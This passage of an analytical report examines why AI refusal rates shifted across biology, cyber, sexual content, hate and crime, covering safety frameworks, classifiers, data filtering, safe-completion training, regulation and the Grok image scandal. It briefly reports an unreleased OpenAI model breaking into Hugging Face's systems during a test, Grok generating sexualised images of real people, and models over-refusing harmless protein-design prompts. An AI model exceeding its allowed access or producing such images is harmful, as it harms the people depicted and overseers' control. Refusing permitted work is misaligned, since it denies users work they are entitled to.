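| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Known weapons: significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use one that could cause a catastrophe. New weapons: replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | None |
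| OpenAI (version 2) | High: giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without a human | High: adding significantly to existing ways of causing severe harm. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets from a broad instruction |
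| Google DeepMind (version 3.0, 2025) | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Heightening the risk of severe harm if there are no safeguards |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its newest on 2 December. OpenAI's thresholds are less settled. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was replacing its framework, most of which dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI still used the existing cyber threshold to classify GPT-6 Astra.

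OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

Anthropic's equivalent safeguards are called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they include safety classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks, and security against the theft of the model's weights. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and turned some of its promises into industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic still commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

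None of the three companies has a threshold for erotica, hate speech or fraud. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, the closest are Cohere's, which lists child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's, which lists large-scale unlawful discrimination. METR doesn't count either among the nine with capability thresholds. Models have been able to write erotica and insults for years, so, as with fraud, companies have no new ability to watch for.

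This matches the broad pattern, but developers also tightened their models where no threshold applied. For instance, ChatGPT became much better at responding to delusions, and newer GPT and Claude models became less willing to argue for violence. Google's framework does cover harmful manipulation, yet at its low reasoning setting Gemini 3 Pro was far more willing than its predecessor to argue for terrorism, so including a danger in a framework evidently doesn't guarantee that the next model will refuse more.

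### Two Claude models released together

Thresholds caused the tightening only if developers added safeguards because they were nearing a threshold, and those safeguards led to more refusals. Safeguards almost certainly do lead to refusals, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused most requests for exploits but completed most of them once OpenAI removed its guardrails. It is harder to tell whether developers added the safeguards because of a threshold.

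The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025. Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold, but judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them. It made the same distinction that autumn between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table compares how often the four models refused BioTIER's hazardous biology prompts.

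| Model | Released | ASL-3 safeguards | Hazardous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes | just above 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes | just above 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | No | 41.1% |

Opus 4 refused about 360 of the 398 prompts, and Sonnet 4 refused about 112. Marshall and colleagues attribute this concentration of refusals in Anthropic's most capable models to ASL-3. The comparison holds company, release date and test constant.

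However, Opus 4 is also larger and more capable than Sonnet 4, so it might be better at recognising a dangerous question, and Anthropic may have trained it differently. Size seems to matter at OpenAI, where GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the prompts and its smaller versions, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, refused 59.6% and 46.9%. But those gaps of 14 and 27 percentage points are much smaller than the gap of about 62 between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

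Sonnet 4.5 is another reason to doubt that size explains the Claude results. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle size, and its refusal rate rose from 28.1% to over 90% in a single release, the one that moved the line to ASL-3. Refusals also appear to have risen abruptly rather than gradually as ability increased, since none of the Claude models tested scored between 41.1% and 90%.

Anthropic's classifiers are probably that switch, because Weidener and colleagues found signs that most refusals by later Claude models came from software around the model. Running Opus 4 on BioTIER with its classifiers turned off would show how much of the gap they cause. Even without that test, the comparison is strong evidence that Anthropic's threshold decisions determined which of its models refused most biology questions.

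### OpenAI's record in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's models don't show the same switch in biology. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, refused 73.1% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology soon, which implies that o3 had not. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August and treated as High, refused 73.4%. If crossing the threshold had caused the tightening, GPT-5 should have refused noticeably more than o3.

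The jump may be hidden because Marshall and colleagues tested both models in spring 2026, and OpenAI could have put stricter filters on o3 after GPT-5 crossed the threshold. But OpenAI can't have put such filters on all its older models, because the GPT-4 series still refused only 11–26% of the prompts and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, refused fewer than half.

The link is easier to see in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in that field in February 2026, and it reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. In August it concluded that Astra might be Critical. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it added protections.

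A company that accepts the expense of delays and extra safeguards is probably taking its threshold seriously, and Constantin reports that the new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost. But one of OpenAI's unreleased models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Constantin names both events as reasons for the rewritten framework, and the break-in might have led to much of the new monitoring even without a threshold.

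Astra's safeguards also show why refusals of direct requests are an imperfect measure of a threshold's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol already refused almost all direct requests for exploits, so Astra had little room to improve there, but it refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that developers make a strong case that their restrictions are hard to get around, and it sets no target for how many direct requests a model should refuse.

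### Refusals that changed without a new classification

If capability thresholds controlled how strict a model was, its refusal rate should stay fairly steady until the developer changed its assessment of the danger. Three changes in 2026 don't fit this pattern.

| Model | Developer's assessment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May to July | Below Google's critical level | Refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% |
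| GPT-5.5, May to July | High | Refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Effectively no change in dangerous biology abilities | Refusals of harmless protein-design prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6% |

Gemini is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because Gemini 3 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical level. Marshall and colleagues note that Google took precautions with both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those precautions could explain why the Gemini 3 models refused more than the Gemini 2.5 models. They don't explain the further rise of 28 percentage points between May and July, because Google had already reported them when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February.

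The fall in GPT-5.5's refusals did not necessarily break OpenAI's rules. A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI can meet that standard without refusing a fixed share of questions. For example, OpenAI might have decided that some of BioTIER's 149 research-methods prompts were safe to answer. That could not explain the whole fall, because the extra answers covered many topics, including some of the most dangerous. By July, GPT-5.5 refused far fewer hazardous prompts than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though OpenAI had judged its model to be over the relevant threshold and Google had not.

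Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by capability thresholds. Anthropic judged the model's dangerous biology abilities to be about the same as Opus 4.6's, and both models already had ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic must therefore have changed something other than its view of the danger, most likely the classifier. A threshold can require a developer to have a classifier, but the developer still decides how sensitive to make it, and that decision can change refusal rates by 40 percentage points.

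### Strict models without a threshold

Anthropic restricts help with hacking even though its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which suggests that tightening doesn't require a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". These models include Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well as the more capable Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of looser access, much as they can at OpenAI.

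METR listed cyber operations among the dangers covered by the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, so Anthropic had been watching the subject. But none of its current thresholds could have triggered these blocks. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic saw its models becoming useful to attackers and responded. OpenAI might have done the same without a written threshold. If so, rising ability caused the tightening at both companies, and OpenAI's framework mainly affected how formal its process was.

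Like the original explanation, that account predicts stricter handling of biology and hacking, where new abilities make models more dangerous, and no particular change for erotica. But it does not attribute the stricter handling to the written threshold.

Kimi K2.6 is weak evidence for or against the idea that thresholds caused the tightening, because it refused heavily in RefusalBench but wasn't similarly strict in BioTIER. Its RefusalBench result alone would make it another strict model without a threshold, since its developer, Moonshot, was not among the twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025.

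Comparing all the developers in BioTIER gives the framework explanation some support. Five of the ten were on METR's list (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and five were not (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai). Every company with a framework except Meta had at least one model that refused at least half of the hazardous prompts, and Meta's only model in BioTIER was the ageing Llama 3.3. No model from a company without a framework refused that many.

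This doesn't prove that frameworks make models stricter, because a company that worries about biological weapons is more likely both to write a framework and to train its models to refuse. Most of the models from the five companies without frameworks also have downloadable weights, so anyone can run them without the developer's classifiers. Those companies couldn't have copied Anthropic's approach just by adopting its policy.

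### Could developers have acted early?

Thresholds could still have caused the tightening if developers act before a model formally reaches one, and there is good evidence that they do. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests that it had specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under that rule, uncertainty is enough to trigger safeguards, which is why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. Google's alert threshold serves a similar purpose. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it described how it was strengthening their safeguards.

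Early action could also explain o3. METR notes that OpenAI had already rated o1-preview and o1-mini a "medium" biological risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. In February 2025 OpenAI said that some of its models were close to being able to help novices as well. It had released o3-mini a few weeks earlier, and it released o4-mini alongside o3 in April. On BioTIER, o3-mini refused between 30% and 50% of requests, while o4-mini refused 72.4%. Both are small models that reason before answering, so neither size nor the switch to reasoning explains the difference. One would expect this timing if OpenAI had tightened its models because it saw the threshold coming.

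But this reply, if used too freely, would make the explanation impossible to test, because any refusal rate would fit it. A model that became stricter before reaching a threshold would count as early action, and one that became stricter afterwards would count as following the rules. If a model became looser, one could always say that it previously had more safeguards than it needed.

Developers can also change their thresholds. In 2024 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate on their own. It downgraded this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it decided that such abilities didn't require ASL-3. It revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but thresholds constrain a company less than its policy suggests if it can change them as its models get close.

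The explanation can still be tested if it is held to specific predictions. For instance, models that a developer judges to be well short of a threshold should stay permissive while the developer's more capable models become strict. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 fit this prediction. Large changes in refusals should also come soon after new findings about what a model can do. The o4-mini result roughly fits, but Gemini's rise in summer 2026 and the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 don't, at least based on what Google and Anthropic have published.

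All three companies' thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons. If the thresholds caused the tightening, refusals should have risen for both, but the evidence on chemistry is too thin to show whether they did.

Outsiders would need dated records of each company's findings and safeguards to check the timing properly. Anthropic has begun to provide something similar under a policy that now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what its models can do, which safeguards they have, and any notable changes since the last report. If a later Claude model's refusals jump as Opus 4.7's did, these reports should make it easier to tell whether Anthropic found a new danger or only adjusted a filter.

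## Did training data and training methods move the categories apart?

A threshold can require a developer to add safeguards, but the model itself refuses only if training has taught it to. A developer can remove dangerous text before the model learns from it, teach refusals on some subjects more than others, or change how much training rewards partial help. Later training explains more about refusals than removing text does, which explains very little. Its effect is clearest for gore, sexual content, hate and crime, but it can't explain the sharpest swings in biology during 2026.

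### Removing dangerous text

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it in how to respond to users, which is called post-training. If the pretraining text includes nothing about dangerous biology, the model should contain little information about the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several mid-sized models from scratch. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of words such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage of pretraining, and those it judged harmless were restored.

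O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on these questions by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they also had the models rate each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

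A finer filter can remove single words or phrases and keep the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to learn anything dangerous. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but none in more distant subjects.

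Any filter makes mistakes, so a developer has to either miss some dangerous text or lose some useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining the dangerous knowledge to a dedicated part of the model's weights and then deleting that part. When the researchers used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off than filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that the method can also produce two models from one training run, with the complete one reserved for trusted users.

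### Why ignorance is not refusal

A model with no knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's models trained on filtered data described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. BioTIER's graders would probably count this as an answer and treat a vaguer reply as a refusal, so filtering could slightly raise a model's refusal score without training it to refuse.

O'Brien and colleagues gave their models no chat training. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. A filtered chatbot with a search tool might do the same unless its developer had also trained it to refuse.

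More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which was already filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining data before its models became strict about biology. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI filtered their pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and taught the models to refuse in a separate step, during post-training. Yet GPT-4o itself answered most of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. OpenAI may have filtered later models more heavily, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mention filtering give precise details of what they removed.

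Filtering can still affect how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained without medical words refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health ones. So a crude filter might contribute to over-refusal, but there is no evidence that this has happened in a released chatbot.

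Their filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, because they had learned little about either. This would be a problem in biology, where a developer wants the model to refuse some virology questions and answer others.

Filtering also suits some categories better than others. A developer can try to remove specialist knowledge about biological weapons, but not the ordinary writing skill needed for a scam email. For hate, filtering may backfire, because earlier studies cited by Rathi and Radford found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering could therefore make models less knowledgeable about biological weapons without making them less capable of fraud, but refusal rates might not reflect this difference in ability.

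### Which refusals developers teach

In post-training, developers show a model examples of good answers and reward it for producing similar ones. If the examples contain many refusals of one kind of request and few of another, the model will probably learn to refuse the first kind more reliably. Developers rarely publish these examples.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) is a partial substitute. It sorts 8,650 refusals from public training sets into 16 categories. Some categories cover things a model should not do, such as breaking the law or revealing private information. Others cover things it cannot do, such as answering a question about events after its training ended. More than half of the refusals came from one large collection of chatbot conversations.

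None of the refusals concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer who relied on these sets alone would give a model no direct examples of refusing a question about anthrax. That might help explain why some models with downloadable weights answer nearly all of BioTIER's hazardous questions, but checking this would require their developers' training data to be public.

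The audit is less useful for comparing sexual content with hate, because it puts explicit, racist and violent material in a single category. The categories were also hard to apply. Four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals chosen for variety, and all four agreed on a single category for only 27% of them.

The audit does not establish that the mix of refusals in training data correlates strongly with how released models behave, although the claim is plausible and Weidener and colleagues cite the audit as evidence for it. The audit's researchers classified existing refusals and tested software for classifying more of them, but they did not train models on different mixes and compare the results.

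One of the audit's examples uses the same request for a steamy train story as OpenAI's Model Spec, but its answer is a flat refusal, while the Spec's is a suggestive story. A developer who replaced enough refusals of this kind with stories would make a model more willing to write about sex without affecting what it had learned about nerve agents.

### How safe completion scores an answer

OpenAI changed its training method with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, had learned to reason about OpenAI's written policies and then either comply or refuse. The new method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), rewards the model for giving as much help as those policies allow.

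Each training prompt belongs to a safety category with its own written policy. OpenAI gives an existing model the prompt and the policy, and that model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the remaining examples without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it unaided. It can answer in full, give general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

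In the next stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A severe policy violation gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets a score between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions. Four answers to a question about car theft might score as follows (the scores are invented).

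| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Broad overview of well-known methods | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Overview with some practical detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The overview receives the highest reward. A flat refusal is safe but receives little, so training encourages the model to offer something useful.

The older method depended on judging the request, which made it sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical details needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when they asked for the same details more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the wording was neutral, but it pointed to safety standards and offered to draft questions for a supplier.

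Intent still matters under the new method. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should, under the policy, withhold even general information that it could give someone else.

OpenAI presents the firework answer as a safe completion, but it would count as a refusal under Marshall and colleagues' rule for BioTIER because the answer leaves out what the user asked for. Switching to safe completion can therefore make a model more helpful without lowering its refusal rate.

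### What changed between o3 and GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers per prompt. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differ in many ways besides safety training. They also compared two experimental models that differed only in whether OpenAI had trained them with refusals or with safe completions.

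Another model graded the answers and sorted the prompts by apparent intent. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts, 10 points higher on malicious ones, and also higher on benign ones. The gap between the two models differed more by harm category than by intent.

| Category | Share of prompts | Safe completion against refusal training, experimental models | GPT-5 against o3 |
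|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit (crime, hacking, weapons) | 67.13% | Safer on dual-use prompts, slightly less safe on malicious ones | Safer, most clearly on dual-use and malicious prompts |
| Hate | 13.65% | Clear gain on malicious prompts | Safer, most clearly on malicious prompts |
| Sensitive information | 9.81% | No large change in safety | Safer, by a smaller margin |
| Erotic | 9.41% | No large change in safety | Safer, most clearly on malicious prompts |

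Most of the dual-use prompts were in the illicit category, so the 9-point gain is weak evidence about erotica or hate. The "illicit" label also combines fraud, cybercrime and biological weapons, and the rest of the evidence suggests that developers handle these very differently.

These safety scores depend on OpenAI's own policies, one of which had just changed. The old policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. To check that the gains didn't depend on OpenAI's rules, Yuan and colleagues had reviewers who hadn't seen the policy compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%.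 This supports the result for crime, but the reviewers did not rate the other three categories.

A separate test used 620 biology prompts. Among the answers that broke the policy, 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But on the same prompts, the experimental model trained with safe completions was no safer than the one trained with refusals, though it was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. This is consistent with BioTIER's results, in which o3 and GPT-5 refused almost the same share of hazardous prompts. Safe-completion training may have made GPT-5's policy-breaking answers less dangerous, but it did not cause the rise in biology refusals, most of which happened before the method was introduced.

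### One method, separate rules

A single training method can move categories apart because each category has its own policy. Suppose OpenAI decided to allow explicit scenes between adults. The safety score for such a scene would go from 0 to 1, and its reward would rise from zero to the maximum. Instructions for making a pathogen would still get no reward, so the models' behaviour in the two categories would diverge even though the reward formula was the same for both.

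Even if policies stayed the same, training could change compliance more in some categories than in others. Safe completion matters most for ambiguous requests, which are common in biology and hacking and rarer in hate. Developers can also give one category more training examples than another.

Between o3 and GPT-5, however, all four categories moved in the same direction. They diverged more clearly in the next release, GPT-5.1, although OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* confirms that both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5 already used safe-completion training. The table gives failure rates on hard conversations from OpenAI's November 2025 system card.

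| Category | GPT-5 Thinking → GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant (October) → GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 18.5% → 25.3% | 25.5% → 16.4% |
| Hate | 11.7% → 16.1% | 19.4% → 10.3% |
| Sexual content | 9.4% → 10.5% | 4.9% → 8.3% |
| Non-violent crime | 13.5% → 14.0% | 19.3% → 14.7% |

On harassment and hate, the reasoning model got worse while the quick model got better. Some of these gaps may be chance. If they are real, the general training method can't be the cause, because it should have changed both models in the same direction. The examples and rewards OpenAI used for each model are a better explanation.

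OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoning model had done worse on harassment, hate and sexual content, and said it was working on them. Failures in all three categories then fell with GPT-5.2. This suggests that OpenAI targeted those categories, but failures also fell on gore and both kinds of crime, so the improvement may have been more general.

GPT-5.4 is a better example of categories moving apart. According to OpenAI's card for the model, the failure rate on non-violent crime fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero, while the rate on gore rose from 9.1% to 16.9%. The April card also shows crime failures falling and gore failures rising, but its fall for crime is much smaller. OpenAI runs these tests without the safeguards around the model, so a new classifier can't explain the changes.

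### Where training remains a live explanation

Training cannot explain most of the changes in biology after release. The underlying model stayed the same when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filter, and system-level blocks account for Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise in summer 2026 and for Opus 5.5's swing within a single week. Software around the model probably produced most of the earlier Claude models' refusals too. (Classifiers learn from training data too, but a developer can retrain one without touching the main model.)

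A rapid change in a model's behavior can still result from training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant within seven weeks for the October 2025 mental health update. On OpenAI's hard conversations, the model's failure rate on gore also fell from 17.1% to 4.7%, though gore was not the announced purpose. Either training on one subject affected another, or OpenAI changed more than it announced. A change within weeks is evidence against training only when there is also evidence of system-level blocks or an unchanged model.

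Training probably contributed to the earlier rises in biology refusals. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in May 2026 were system-level blocks, so training is the most likely reason it refused more than the Gemini 2.5 models. At OpenAI, refusals jumped with o1, which had learned to reason about written policies. That method probably contributed to the jump, but o3-mini, another reasoning model, refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts. The method may be effective only when the policy and examples are also strict about biology.

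In cybersecurity, guardrails stop most ordinary requests for exploits, but the model's own training is the main limit on more advanced requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced requests even without its guardrails, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, after further training, completed nearly all of them. This is the strongest evidence that post-training can greatly change a model's behaviour in one category.

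Training may also explain the changes in gore, sexual content, hate and non-violent crime, where OpenAI tested the models without their outer safeguards. The evidence is weakest for hate, because of the grading error and the merged tests. OpenAI's trouble with adult mode suggests that training strongly influenced what sexual content the models would write.

For fraud, the improvement in OpenAI's agents may come from training, but OpenAI has published too little about its training methods to support a firmer conclusion.

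None of this explains why a developer chose to train a model more strictly on one subject than another. In its published controlled experiment, OpenAI changed the training method for every category at once. To measure how much the training itself contributes, it could repeat the experiment and change only one category's policy.

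## Did law, lawsuits or customer demand drive the changes?

Outside pressure explains some of the changes well and others hardly at all. Regulators pushed xAI to restrict sexualised images of real people, and complaints from security researchers helped persuade OpenAI to train a model that refuses less of their work. Lawsuits probably sped up OpenAI's changes on self-harm. But in weapons-relevant biology, the main laws came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become strict.

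Comparing dates can help rule out a cause, but companies usually know a law is coming months ahead, so a change made shortly before a law took effect may still be due to it. Companies' stated reasons also help, but a company defending a lawsuit has good reason not to admit that the lawsuit changed its product.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

Two sets of rules cover the same dangers as safety frameworks. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess and limit the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic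 risks and to follow it.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Both models refused most of BioTIER's hazardous biology prompts. OpenAI may have tightened o1 after its release, but Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards already in place, two months before the EU finished its code.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem more likely to have influenced the law than the reverse, although they could have been preparing for the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, and SB 53 largely required what the leading companies were already doing voluntarily.

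Google's timing fits a legal explanation better, because its models became much stricter with the Gemini 3 series, which came after both the code and the signing of SB 53. Mistral is an awkward case for the same explanation. It is a French company and signed the EU's code, yet its models went on refusing only about one in ten hazardous prompts. (The safety chapter applies only above a certain scale of training, so it may not cover those models.)

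Neither set of rules requires a model to refuse a particular share of dangerous questions. The European Commission's power to fine developers under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The developers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 all faced this deadline, but in the months before it, Gemini's refusals rose while the other two models' refusals fell. Preparation for the deadline could explain Gemini's increase, but it would not explain why the other two refused less.

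OpenAI added its cybersecurity safeguards from December 2025 onwards, after both sets of rules existed. The rules may have motivated OpenAI, but this is only an inference, because it attributed the February 2026 safeguards to its own framework.

### A law about particular answers

China's rules are much more specific about content. The government's interim measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, forbid, among other things, material that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must complete a security assessment before they release a service that could influence public opinion. The internet regulator then audits how models answer politically sensitive questions.

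In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones from 2023 and 2025. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, typically in 100 separate conversations. The table gives refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
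| ChatGLM | 10% |
| The five American models | 0–2.8% |

Pan and Xu detected refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", so these figures leave out evasive answers. They counted wrong answers separately. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be censorship, or the model may have made it up because its training data contained very little about him.

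Pan and Xu also asked the same questions in English, because the gap might come from Chinese training text rather than pressure on the companies. Decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. Models refused less often in English, but the language made much less difference than the country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. If weaker technology or different customers were the main cause, the gap should have been similar on those questions too.

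Pan and Xu also tested a version of ChatGLM released before the measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This before-and-after comparison is weak because it includes only one earlier model, whose academic origins might explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

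DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model from the company whose model this study tested, refused hardly any of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. The two tests are too different to compare their refusal rates directly. Still, a developer whose models tend to refuse questions about dissidents but seldom refuse hazardous ones about pathogens may be training them to give the refusals that its regulator checks. California and the EU let developers decide which questions to refuse, so their rules should have a weaker and less uniform effect, if any, on refusal rates.

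### Grok's sexualised images

The clearest case of regulators changing a model's behaviour involved images rather than text. In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, its social network, where anyone could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photos.

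In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images over 11 days, using a broader definition that included men and children.

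The group based its figure for children on a random sample of 20,000 images, 101 of which it judged to be sexualised images of children. That scales up to about 23,000 images, though sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Its definition also counted people in swimwear or underwear, so some of the images may not have been illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the group's method supports.

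Regulators and the company moved within days of each other.

| January 2026 | Regulators | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by the 9th | |
| 8th | | X limits Grok's image creation to paying users |
| 12th | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14th | | xAI restricts image editing for all Grok users |
| 15th | Ofcom welcomes the change but continues its investigation | |
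| 26th | The European Commission opens an investigation | |

These dates come from Conger and colleagues, an Ofcom announcement (2026) and the European Commission's announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Reuters reported in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) that the 14 January restrictions followed concerns among regulators around the world.

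X linked the change to the law when it said it would block images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Newswav. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) notes that regulators had banned Grok, notably in Malaysia, and that safety measures later led some of them to lift their bans.

The restrictions were patchy. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private.

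Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and one another. In mid-January, just after the new restrictions, Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts, including 17 where the reporter had said that the picture would be used to degrade the person. In late January, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could easily be chance. Grok replied that a request was inappropriate in only seven cases across both rounds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama were given identical or near-identical prompts and refused them all.

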